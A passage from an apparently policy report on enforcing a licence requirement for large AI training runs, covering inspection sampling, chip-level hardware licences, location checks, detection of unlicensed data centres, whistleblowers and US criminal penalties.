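or about 95 percent. The size of the site hardly matters, and 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000.

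This assumes that the register is complete, that the inspector chooses the chips, that the developer cannot swap or clean a chip after learning it has been picked, and that a misused chip always shows evidence of misuse. If only half of the misused chips carried evidence, the chance of catching the developer would fall to 78 percent. If the developer diverted only 0.1 percent of its chips, 300 checks would catch it just 26 percent of the time, and the inspector would need about 3,000 checks to restore the 95 percent chance.

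At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent is 1,000 chips, which would take about nine and a half months to perform 10^25 operations. The inspector could therefore spread the 300 checks over that period, at about 32 a month, and have the same chance of catching the run before it ended.

Shavit gives a general formula, which for a run lasting a year comes to

checks per year ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − m × d)

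Here p is the desired chance of success, m is the share of chips in the illegal run, and d is the chance that one of those chips holds a useful snapshot. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average and the inspector looks back over 30 days, d is about 0.95. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a year-long run of about 10^26 operations among 100,000 H100s, the inspector needs 60 checks a year. At 10^25 operations, the inspector needs 771, because the run uses fewer chips, which makes them harder to find.

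Those figures cover only the part of a run after it crosses the threshold, since earlier snapshots show nothing illegal. The formula therefore predicts detection only if the run reaches twice the threshold. To catch runs at 10^25 operations, a regulator would have to plan its checks as if the limit were half that.

### Licenses built into the chip

All of these checks can catch a violation only after it has begun. A hardware license would instead stop a chip from joining a large run without permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through this processor, whose firmware can enforce rules.

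Suppose the regulator approves a run of 5 × 10^25 operations on 20,000 chips, ending on March 31. It issues an authorization with a digital signature that only the regulator can produce. Each guarantee processor checks the signature, the list of chips and the date, and exchanges secure messages with the others to keep a running total of operations. If the run exceeds its operation limit or runs past its end date, the chips stop working on it. Smaller jobs would need no authorization, though the firmware might limit how many chips could work together without one.

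The same equipment could confirm that a model took less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. The firmware would need a regular update, perhaps every three months, and the processor would block the chip if the owner didn't install it. Opening the enclosure would erase the keys the chip uses to prove its identity, and could destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

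In a simpler approach called offline licensing, the regulator issues the authorization as a signed file that the owner can load by hand. The chip needs no internet connection, which suits developers that keep their most sensitive computers offline. When the authorization runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads another.

Parts of this system already exist. Many chips will not start with firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, and some can encrypt their work and prove what software they are running. But the complete system, with a guarantee processor and enclosure, is only a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. For chips already in use, Baker and colleagues think external devices may be the best option, since chips with weak security might otherwise need replacing.

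Hardware licenses would need strong security, as an earlier attempt to control how people use chips shows. In 2021 Nvidia added a limit to some graphics cards to make them less useful for mining cryptocurrency. It soon mistakenly published a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 mining software could get around it entirely. A license for AI chips would have much stronger protection, but its attackers might include governments. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can generally defeat its defenses, though usually not without leaving damage that an inspector could find. Hardware licenses would therefore need to be backed up by physical inspections.

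### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Checking a chip's location requires much less new technology. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer without stealing the key.

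Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses similar technology to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can also show which country the chips are in.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose among several kinds, including location signals and audits at the buyer's site. Rehman,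 who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without specifying that they must be random or at short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

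The Act is close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). By December 9, the House had included the Act in its final version of the annual defense bill, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

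The Act would be only a small part of a licensing system. The March text covers chips that companies send abroad or move within a foreign country, so it would not apply to a data center in Texas. It also covers where a chip is, not what it computes. Foster's original plan, which he described to Reuters before the bill's introduction, would also have prevented chips from starting up without a proper export license. In a talk that May, he proposed licenses that expire (Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*). Either feature would move export controls closer to the hardware licenses that Petrie and colleagues describe.

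### Why research is harder to inspect

A law could license only training runs and leave research unrestricted. But better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a government might also restrict some research to keep its threshold effective. Scher examines how inspectors could enforce limits on research under an international halt, which would be much stricter than licensing.

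The main obstacle is that research needs few chips. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with computing capacity equal to fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations, which eight H100s can perform in under four days. If someone used eight chips at a site of 100,000 for forbidden experiments, the 300 random checks that worked well before would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding one of them. A 95 percent chance would require checking about 31,000 chips. The researcher could also use eight chips somewhere else, since Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

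Research is also harder to define. An inspector can check a training run against a numerical limit in a permit, but must understand an experiment to know whether it is forbidden. The same code might test a way to make models safer or a way to train them more cheaply, and some experiments do both. Much of the work happens in conversation or on a whiteboard.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, several of which concern known AI companies. These companies could register research plans in advance, keep records for inspectors and let an AI system review their code. To protect trade secrets, that system could report only suspected violations. Inspectors would need to know that it had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it. The regulator could also station its own auditors inside the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power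 plant since 1978.

A more promising approach is to wait until someone uses the research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer eventually has to test them at scale. Inspectors who review the code for every large training run could look for new methods that didn't come from an approved project. This wouldn't stop the small experiments, but it would make their results harder to use at licensed sites.

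Few people can advance frontier AI, plausibly tens of thousands, so inspectors could in principle keep track of them. But if AI does most of the research, a secret project would need few of those people, and inspectors would also have to monitor what models are working on. Companies already screen their models' conversations for forbidden uses and could screen for AI research too. Inspecting an AI system's work also raises fewer privacy objections than inspecting a person's. However, users can disguise their requests, and screening doesn't cover models running on chips that the regulator doesn't monitor.

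### Trade secrets and staffing

Inspectors would need evidence from the training data, code and weights, which developers want to keep secret. Shavit proposes that the developer and the regulator check training transcripts on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first hands over only fingerprints of its transcript and later loads the files themselves into the cluster. The cluster confirms that the files match the fingerprints, repeats the chosen segments of the training run and reports whether they passed, without showing the inspector the files.

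Thieves might target such clusters. They might also target network taps, because weights pass through the cables that the taps monitor. An inspector visiting a data center could also steal something or plant a device. Shavit suggests that companies worried about visits could remove the storage from the selected machines and send the machines to a neutral site. That protects the data center, but it takes the machines out of use and gives the company a chance to tamper with them on the way.

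Developers would also pay for the pauses during snapshots and for storing transcripts, which include checkpoints that can each take up terabytes. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the rent assumed earlier. Inspection would cost the developer another $1.4 million if it added 1 percent, and another $28 million if it added 20 percent. The higher cost would make cheating more tempting.

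The number of inspectors needed to check chips looks manageable. Shavit estimated that detecting a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take roughly 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The number grows in proportion to the stock of chips, so 50 million chips would require more than 1,100 inspectors. The regulator would need other people to examine transcripts, judge code and interview staff, and the engineers best able to do this can earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

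### Who holds the off-switch

Hardware licenses create a different risk, because whoever issues them can also withhold them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department needed Anthropic's cooperation to take Fable 5 offline. If every large computing job needed a current license, officials could stop a company's work, or the whole industry's at once, without any such cooperation by not renewing licenses. A government might use that power against a company that had criticized it or refused a military contract.

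A cyberattack on the licensing agency or a long government shutdown could halt lawful work once existing authorizations expired. Someone who stole the agency's signing key could approve any run. Longer authorizations would make an outage less damaging but would also give a developer more time to defy a new rule. In three months, for example, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations.

Foreign buyers also have reason to object. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and a remote shutdown function (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A law requiring such features would confirm the suspicion and could push customers toward Chinese chips, which an American regulator could not control.

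Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through the chips. Within one country, these might be the regulator and a court, each with its own key. Petrie and colleagues would publish the full design so that outsiders could look for hidden functions. They would also keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger self-destruction remotely. They suggest that the rules could make some uses irrevocable. A hospital running an approved model, for instance, could keep using its chips whatever happened to the agency that licensed them.

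## How police and intelligence agencies would find unlicensed projects

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about, so someone else would have to find the rest. *AI Regulation*, Avin's University of Cambridge blueprint for regulating frontier models, lists what a government would need before a licensing system could work. One item is the capacity to detect, investigate and prosecute unlicensed training runs, "e.g. by the police or security services". Avin marks both this capacity and the law that would make such training a crime as "Not Started". The blueprint leaves out malicious use by unknown groups with large resources, the groups investigators would most need to find.

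The United States has not started looking for unlicensed AI projects. Training a model without permission is not an offense there, so the FBI has no reason to look for training runs themselves, though it can investigate people who smuggle chips or steal model weights.

### What there is to find

At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If a project wanted to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, it would need

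10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

At 1.4 kilowatts each, these chips draw about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 average American homes. A run of 10^25 operations needs a tenth of the chips and power.

With newer chips, a project needs fewer servers and less power for the same amount of computing. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) counts a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips as equal to 18 H100s, although its power rating is only 40 percent higher than that of an eight-chip H100 server.

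| Run finished in 90 days | H100 chips | Power | B200 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | 45 MW | 14,000 | 28 MW |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,400 | 2.8 MW |

These are rough estimates. Parshall assumes that chips train with shorter numbers, which doubles their speed and would halve every figure in the table.

### Chip sales

AI investigators would probably start with chip sales, much as drug investigators watch chemical sales. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centers, partly because few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC fabricates almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

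Sales records identify the buyer, the quantity and the delivery address. Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million chips with no known owner, still thirty times as many as the larger run in the table needs. A government could identify more of the owners by subpoenaing manufacturers and resellers.

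Sellers of List I chemicals must report suspicious orders, but sellers of AI chips have no such duty for sales within the United States. Many chip exports need a license, and exporters must keep records for five years and show them to the Commerce Department on demand. On October 1, 2026, authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, that would be about 8,000 chips, enough to perform 10^25 operations in five weeks. But selling the same servers to a secret project in California would not have broken any export rule.

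Investigators also rely on sellers to keep honest records. In December, members of both parties questioned whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export controls, The Business Times reported.

### Cloud customers

If a group rents chips instead of buying them, the cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips the group uses and for how long. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, and very few customers rent that much. Under a "know your customer" rule, a term from banking, the provider would have to verify a customer's identity and true owners before renting out large amounts of computing power. In Avin's blueprint, providers block customers who fail this check.

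American providers already do some screening because they may not serve people on sanctions lists, but FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, was still calling for a know-your-customer requirement in June. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS, the export-control agency, power over remote access. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that this would overturn the industry's long-standing assumption that selling computing power is not an export. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another firm, Freshfields, thought it had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill.

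IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank on AI policy, points out that the Senate version covers customers who rent bare machines to train a model but not those who train on a managed service. The bill concerns foreign users, so a licensing law would need its own identity checks to find an American company renting chips for an unlicensed run.

Data centers abroad are harder to monitor. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips they accessed remotely in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict such rentals by attaching conditions to the chips' export licenses, but historically it has not. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably prefer Southeast Asia to the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its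 own soil. If so, the prospect of detection already affects where companies train their models.

### Electricity

A 45-megawatt site needs an agreement with a utility and often a new substation, so the utility learns about it long before the chips are switched on. A 4.5-megawatt site is a large customer but not an unusual one. Some governments have begun to regulate large connections. Texas passed a law in 2025 with special rules for new customers that need 75 megawatts or more, but that threshold is too high to cover either run in the table.

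A running training site uses electricity in a distinctive pattern, because training continues day and night. Engineers measure how steady power use is with the *load factor*, average power divided by peak power. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a training site's is close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. Even a site with 16 H100s would stand out by this measure if it had its own meter. It would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households.

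Utilities have found smaller hidden loads than this. In 2018, one in Chelan County, Washington, found cryptocurrency mines in people's homes by looking for sustained jumps in consumption. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that they did this at some 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power it sent down each line with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This method is only partly relevant to AI because it detects stolen power, and an AI project might pay for its power.

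Meter data also cannot isolate a small group of chips inside a much larger business. For those cases Parshall proposes random visits and calculates how many would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site with hidden chips within two years. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask 16 chips. If someone spread a run of 10^26 operations over 130 of them, inspectors would need to make fewer than 3,000 visits a year. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 sites, which would raise the number of visits to about 24,000 a year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces, makes about 30,000 a year. The calculation optimistically assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips.

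The two-year window assumes that the law also slows AI research. At the current pace of progress, the longest run worth starting is four and a half months by Parshall's formula. The shorter window would not change the number of visits per year much, because a faster run needs proportionally more sites.

Utilities may analyze their own records, but giving them to the government is legally risky. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, until a California judge stopped the program in 2025 for violating state privacy law. In 2024 the federal Energy Information Administration ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, then dropped the survey after an industry group sued. Businesses have weaker privacy protection than households, so a licensing law could probably require reports on large commercial customers.

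### Satellite and heat images

Satellite imagery works well for finding large data centers but poorly for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an experiment by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier detected all the data centers in its sample above 10 megawatts and none of those below.

Cooling equipment explains most of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container, and nothing outside looks unusual.

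A run of 10^26 operations, at 28 to 45 megawatts, is therefore well within what satellites can find if it takes place at one site. The Sanders and Casar bill sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, but a run of that size draws only 2.8 to 4.5 megawatts, which is below the 10-megawatt detection limit, so satellites could miss some runs above the bill's threshold. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner was actively concealing them.

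Infrared images can add evidence that the machines are running, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. But the heat looks the same whatever the chips are computing, so it can't distinguish AI work from cryptocurrency mining. The Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Baker and colleagues describe the step from locating a data center to determining its use as "a large leap".

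Anyone, including a regulator, can buy commercial satellite images. Police can also photograph a site from public airspace, though they need a warrant to scan a home for heat.

### Money and hiring

Financial records are more useful for investigating a suspect than for finding one. Payment records can connect a chip dealer or cloud provider to the people behind a front company. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which since 2022 has joined BIS in asking them to look for signs of export-control evasion. Nobody has asked them to look for unlicensed training. At the rent assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, but one of 10^25 costs about $14 million, and a payment of that size to a cloud provider is an ordinary expense for many companies.

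Hiring and publishing can provide earlier clues. Investigators would have reason to question a company that has no AI product but recruits several engineers experienced in training AI models, or well-known researchers who suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Job advertisements and publications are public, and the FBI may review them for an authorized purpose without evidence of a crime.

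### Informants and whistleblowers

People inside a project can tell investigators what the chips are for, which meters and satellites cannot show. Even a small project has to trust several people. Parshall estimates that 130 sites with 16 chips each would keep one or two technicians busy full time, and adds that electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the equipment.

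Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 such people, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64

or 64 percent. With ten people it is only 18 percent. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that whistleblowers are a good defense against large companies and a poor one against small, loyal groups.

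Employees of AI companies have had reason to keep quiet. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect only people who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, and many of the AI risks that worry employees are not illegal.

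California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risk, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who sees something alarming may not be protected. New York's protection is broader. In September, its attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026).

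In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to people's health or safety, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the defense bill that used nearly the same text but also covered contractors. Sayidali and colleagues call the original bill the strongest proposal so far, though they think it leaves gaps.

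A licensing law would make unlicensed training illegal, so reporting it would count as reporting a crime. But protection from dismissal would do little for someone in a secret project, who would lose the job anyway if the police closed the project and might also face charges. Rewards and immunity from prosecution would matter more. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, and Congress could offer something similar for AI. The FBI could also recruit informants among chip dealers, who may be the first to hear about unusual orders.

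### Intercepted communications

Messages between members of a project could reveal its purpose, its location and whether they knew they needed a permit. Because interception is so intrusive, investigators usually reserve it for known suspects. Inside the United States, they need a court order. Federal law permits telephone wiretaps only for listed crimes, so Congress would have to add unlicensed training to the list.

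The National Security Agency (NSA) has more freedom to intercept foreigners' communications abroad. It could look for foreign officials discussing a secret data center, or for buyers arranging to move chips between countries. If the agency found evidence of a project inside the United States, it would normally pass the lead to the FBI.

### Who would do what

The regulator would handle most of the routine work. It would keep the register of declared sites and could compare it with chip sales, electricity records and satellite images. It would write to or visit any buyer whose chips appeared at no declared site. If the buyer's answers did not make sense, the regulator would refer the case to the FBI, which investigates federal crimes and foreign spying in the United States and can run informants.

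The Bureau of Industry and Security has its own export enforcement agents, who can make arrests and would trace illegally exported chips. The CIA, the NSA and the agencies that operate spy satellites would look for projects abroad. The CIA has no police powers, and the FBI cannot raid a building in another country without that government's consent. If agencies found a site abroad, the United States might therefore respond with a diplomatic complaint or tighter export controls.

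The agencies already work together on technology smuggling. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors in New York announced new charges against three people accused of conspiring to divert American technology to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names the commerce secretary, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division and the FBI's New York office alongside the prosecutors.

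Cooperation is harder when the lead comes from a secret source. An intelligence agency may refuse to let prosecutors reveal an intercept or an agent in court, in which case the FBI would have to establish the same facts by other means. Electricity records are easier to share, including with other governments, because they are generally less sensitive than other intelligence, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

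### False alarms

Unlicensed projects would probably be rare, which makes even a good screening method produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the regulator screens 5,000 sites, five of which are breaking the law. The method flags 90 percent of the unlawful sites and wrongly flags 2 percent of the lawful ones:

unlawful sites flagged = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

lawful sites flagged = 0.02 × 4,995 ≈ 100

Only about 4 percent of the flagged sites house unlicensed projects. If police raided every flagged site, they would search about 100 innocent businesses to find four or five offenders, and could still miss one.

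A lower compute threshold leads to more false alarms, because more sites are large enough to reach it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that use more than 100 kilowatts. Screening 30,000 sites with the same method would produce about 600 false alarms.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first check's. With the same error rates, the two checks together would flag about four sites with unlicensed projects and two without, but they would miss nearly one in five unlicensed projects. Two checks are often wrong about the same site, however. A cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of power all day and needs heavy cooling, so it could look suspicious both to the utility and on a satellite image. Chip records would be a better second check, because cryptocurrency miners mostly use different hardware from AI developers.

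Investigators could start with records they can check without alerting the owner, such as property deeds, building permits and the chip seller's invoices. These would rule out many of the hospitals, factories and mines. Parshall also cites research showing that the pattern of a data center's power use can distinguish training from answering users' questions. For the remaining sites, an official could ask the owner to declare the equipment, or visit and inspect it. A visit could show that a building held AI chips, but the official would still need job records or a witness to prove that someone had used them for a run that required a permit.

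## Criminal charges, raids and their legal limits

Training a model without permission is not yet a federal crime, so Congress would have to create the offense and decide what the accused must have known. A person acts *knowingly* if they are aware of the relevant facts, even if they have never heard of the law. In most federal licensing crimes, acting *willfully* also requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful. A person acts *recklessly* if they see a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it.

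### What prosecutors would have to prove

To convict someone of training without a license, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant carried out or ordered a training run that exceeded the threshold and had no permit. Job records could show how much compute the run used. Knowledge would be harder to prove in a large company, because the engineer who starts a run knows its size but may believe that the legal department has a permit, while the chief executive knows whether there is a permit but may not know that later training pushed the total over the limit.

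Gun cases suggest how courts would decide what a defendant must have known to be convicted in an AI case. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man with an unregistered rifle capable of automatic fire was guilty only if he knew it could fire that way. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), it upheld the conviction of a man who had dealt in guns without a license. Prosecutors had to prove that Bryan knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew about the licensing requirement. He had bought the guns through front men and assured them that he would file off the serial numbers, which was good evidence that he knew his conduct was illegal. In an AI case, false invoices or disguised servers could be evidence of the same knowledge.

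If the law makes attempt a crime, police could act before a training run crosses the threshold. An attempt requires intent and a substantial step toward the offense. The settings for a run normally specify the size of the model and the amount of data. Settings for 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens mean a run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and they would be strong evidence of an attempt even if police stopped the run on its first day.

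Lying to the regulator is already a crime. The general false-statements law carries up to five years in prison for knowingly and willfully telling a federal agency something false that could influence its decision. The law doesn't cover honest mistakes, and experts can disagree about how to count operations, so prosecutors would look for two sets of figures, one for the engineers and one for the regulator. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years.

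Evading a pause is harder to define. A developer that trains a smaller model to stay below the threshold is obeying the law, while one that splits a large run into several small ones is getting around it. Banking law has the same problem with customers who split up cash transactions to avoid the reports banks must file on those above $10,000. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had done this, because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting the transactions was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months. An AI statute could likewise make it a crime to split a run to avoid the permit rules, whether or not the developer knew that this was illegal.

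Disobeying a direct order would be easier to prove, because a developer that kept a model running after officials served a shutdown order could hardly claim ignorance. Under the House "kill switch" bill, the Department of Homeland Security would issue these orders, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to comply.

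Whether a chip supplier can be convicted of conspiring with a buyer depends on how much the supplier knew about the buyer. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers could not be convicted of conspiracy because the evidence did not show that they knew of one. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld a drug company's conviction because the company had kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could use. The Court stressed that morphine, unlike sugar, was a restricted product. AI chips sold within the United States are currently more like sugar in this respect. If Congress required sellers to register and report large orders, a seller who ignored signs of a buyer's crime would be easier to convict.

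Congress could also copy the "reasonable cause to believe" standard from the drug law's rule on ingredients. Even without such wording, courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A chip dealer who strongly suspects the truth and avoids asking can be guilty, but one who is merely careless usually is not.

### Penalties

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, though only "in some cases", according to Cappelletti. The bill would also reportedly bar offenders from the AI industry for ten years. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the penalties would apply to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause. The announcement describes the prison term as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully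 developing nuclear weapons.

The comparison understates the penalties in nuclear law, which sets a minimum sentence of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authorization. Twenty years is the maximum for a related crime, helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program. Operating a nuclear reactor without a license is a closer parallel to unlicensed training, and it normally carries at most ten years.

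| Law | Conduct | Penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Violating or evading the ban or pause | Up to 20 years |
| S. 2938 (proposed) | Releasing an advanced model without taking part in federal tests | No prison term; at least $1 million a day |
| Atomic Energy Act | Making or possessing an atomic weapon | 25 years to life |
| Atomic Energy Act | Willfully operating a reactor without a license | Up to 10 years; up to life if meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation |
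| Export Control Reform Act | Willfully exporting without a required license | Up to 20 years |
| Controlled Substances Act | Distributing large quantities of heroin or methamphetamine | 10 years to life |
| Controlled Substances Act | Possessing a List I chemical to make an illegal drug | Up to 20 years |

Sentences near these maximums are uncommon for first offenders outside drug law, because federal judges also consider the harm done and the defendant's record. The mental state the Act requires for a conviction may matter more than its maximum sentence. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill. Export law has the same 20-year maximum but requires willfulness. Under the Act, a manager who knew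 a model might turn out to have a forbidden ability, and trained it anyway without good reason, could therefore go to prison without having wanted or expected the model to have that ability.

Companies cannot go to prison, so the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose highest fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business and continue operating.

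Dissolution is also very hard to reverse. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by shredding documents about Enron, its client. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had lost nearly all of its 28,000 American employees. An AI statute could reduce this danger by delaying dissolution until appeals are over, while a court-appointed monitor runs the company. The statute would also have to keep the company's models out of the liquidation, since creditors would otherwise want to sell the weights to the highest bidder.

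The fine in Senator Hawley's S. 2938, now before a U.S. Senate committee, is far milder. At $1 million a day, a developer would pay $365 million for a year of violations, which is under 2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The $1 million is a minimum, though, and a month of fines might put a startup out of business. The government would also not have to prove a criminal state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

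An earlier proposal combined licensing with a ban. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a company the State Department had commissioned to study AI risks, published an action plan called *Defense in Depth*. TIME reported that the plan recommended making it illegal to train models with more than a certain amount of compute and requiring government permission above a lower threshold. The plan also urged officials to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail time as a possible penalty. No permits would be available above the upper limit, so prosecutors in those cases would not have to argue about what a permit covered.

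Prosecutors have begun to prepare for AI cases under existing law. On December 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use what it calls "Super Intelligence". According to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026), officials emphasized controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. The guidance creates no new offense, but prosecutors usually consider compliance programs when deciding whether to charge a company for what its employees did.

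### How a raid would work

Investigators would need probable cause to search an unlicensed site, as they do for a drug laboratory. Chip invoices under a false name, together with an engineer's account of the training run, would probably be enough. Heavy power use alone would not, because most sites that use a lot of power are lawful. Investigators would swear to the facts in an affidavit, and a judge would issue a warrant describing the place to search and the things to seize.

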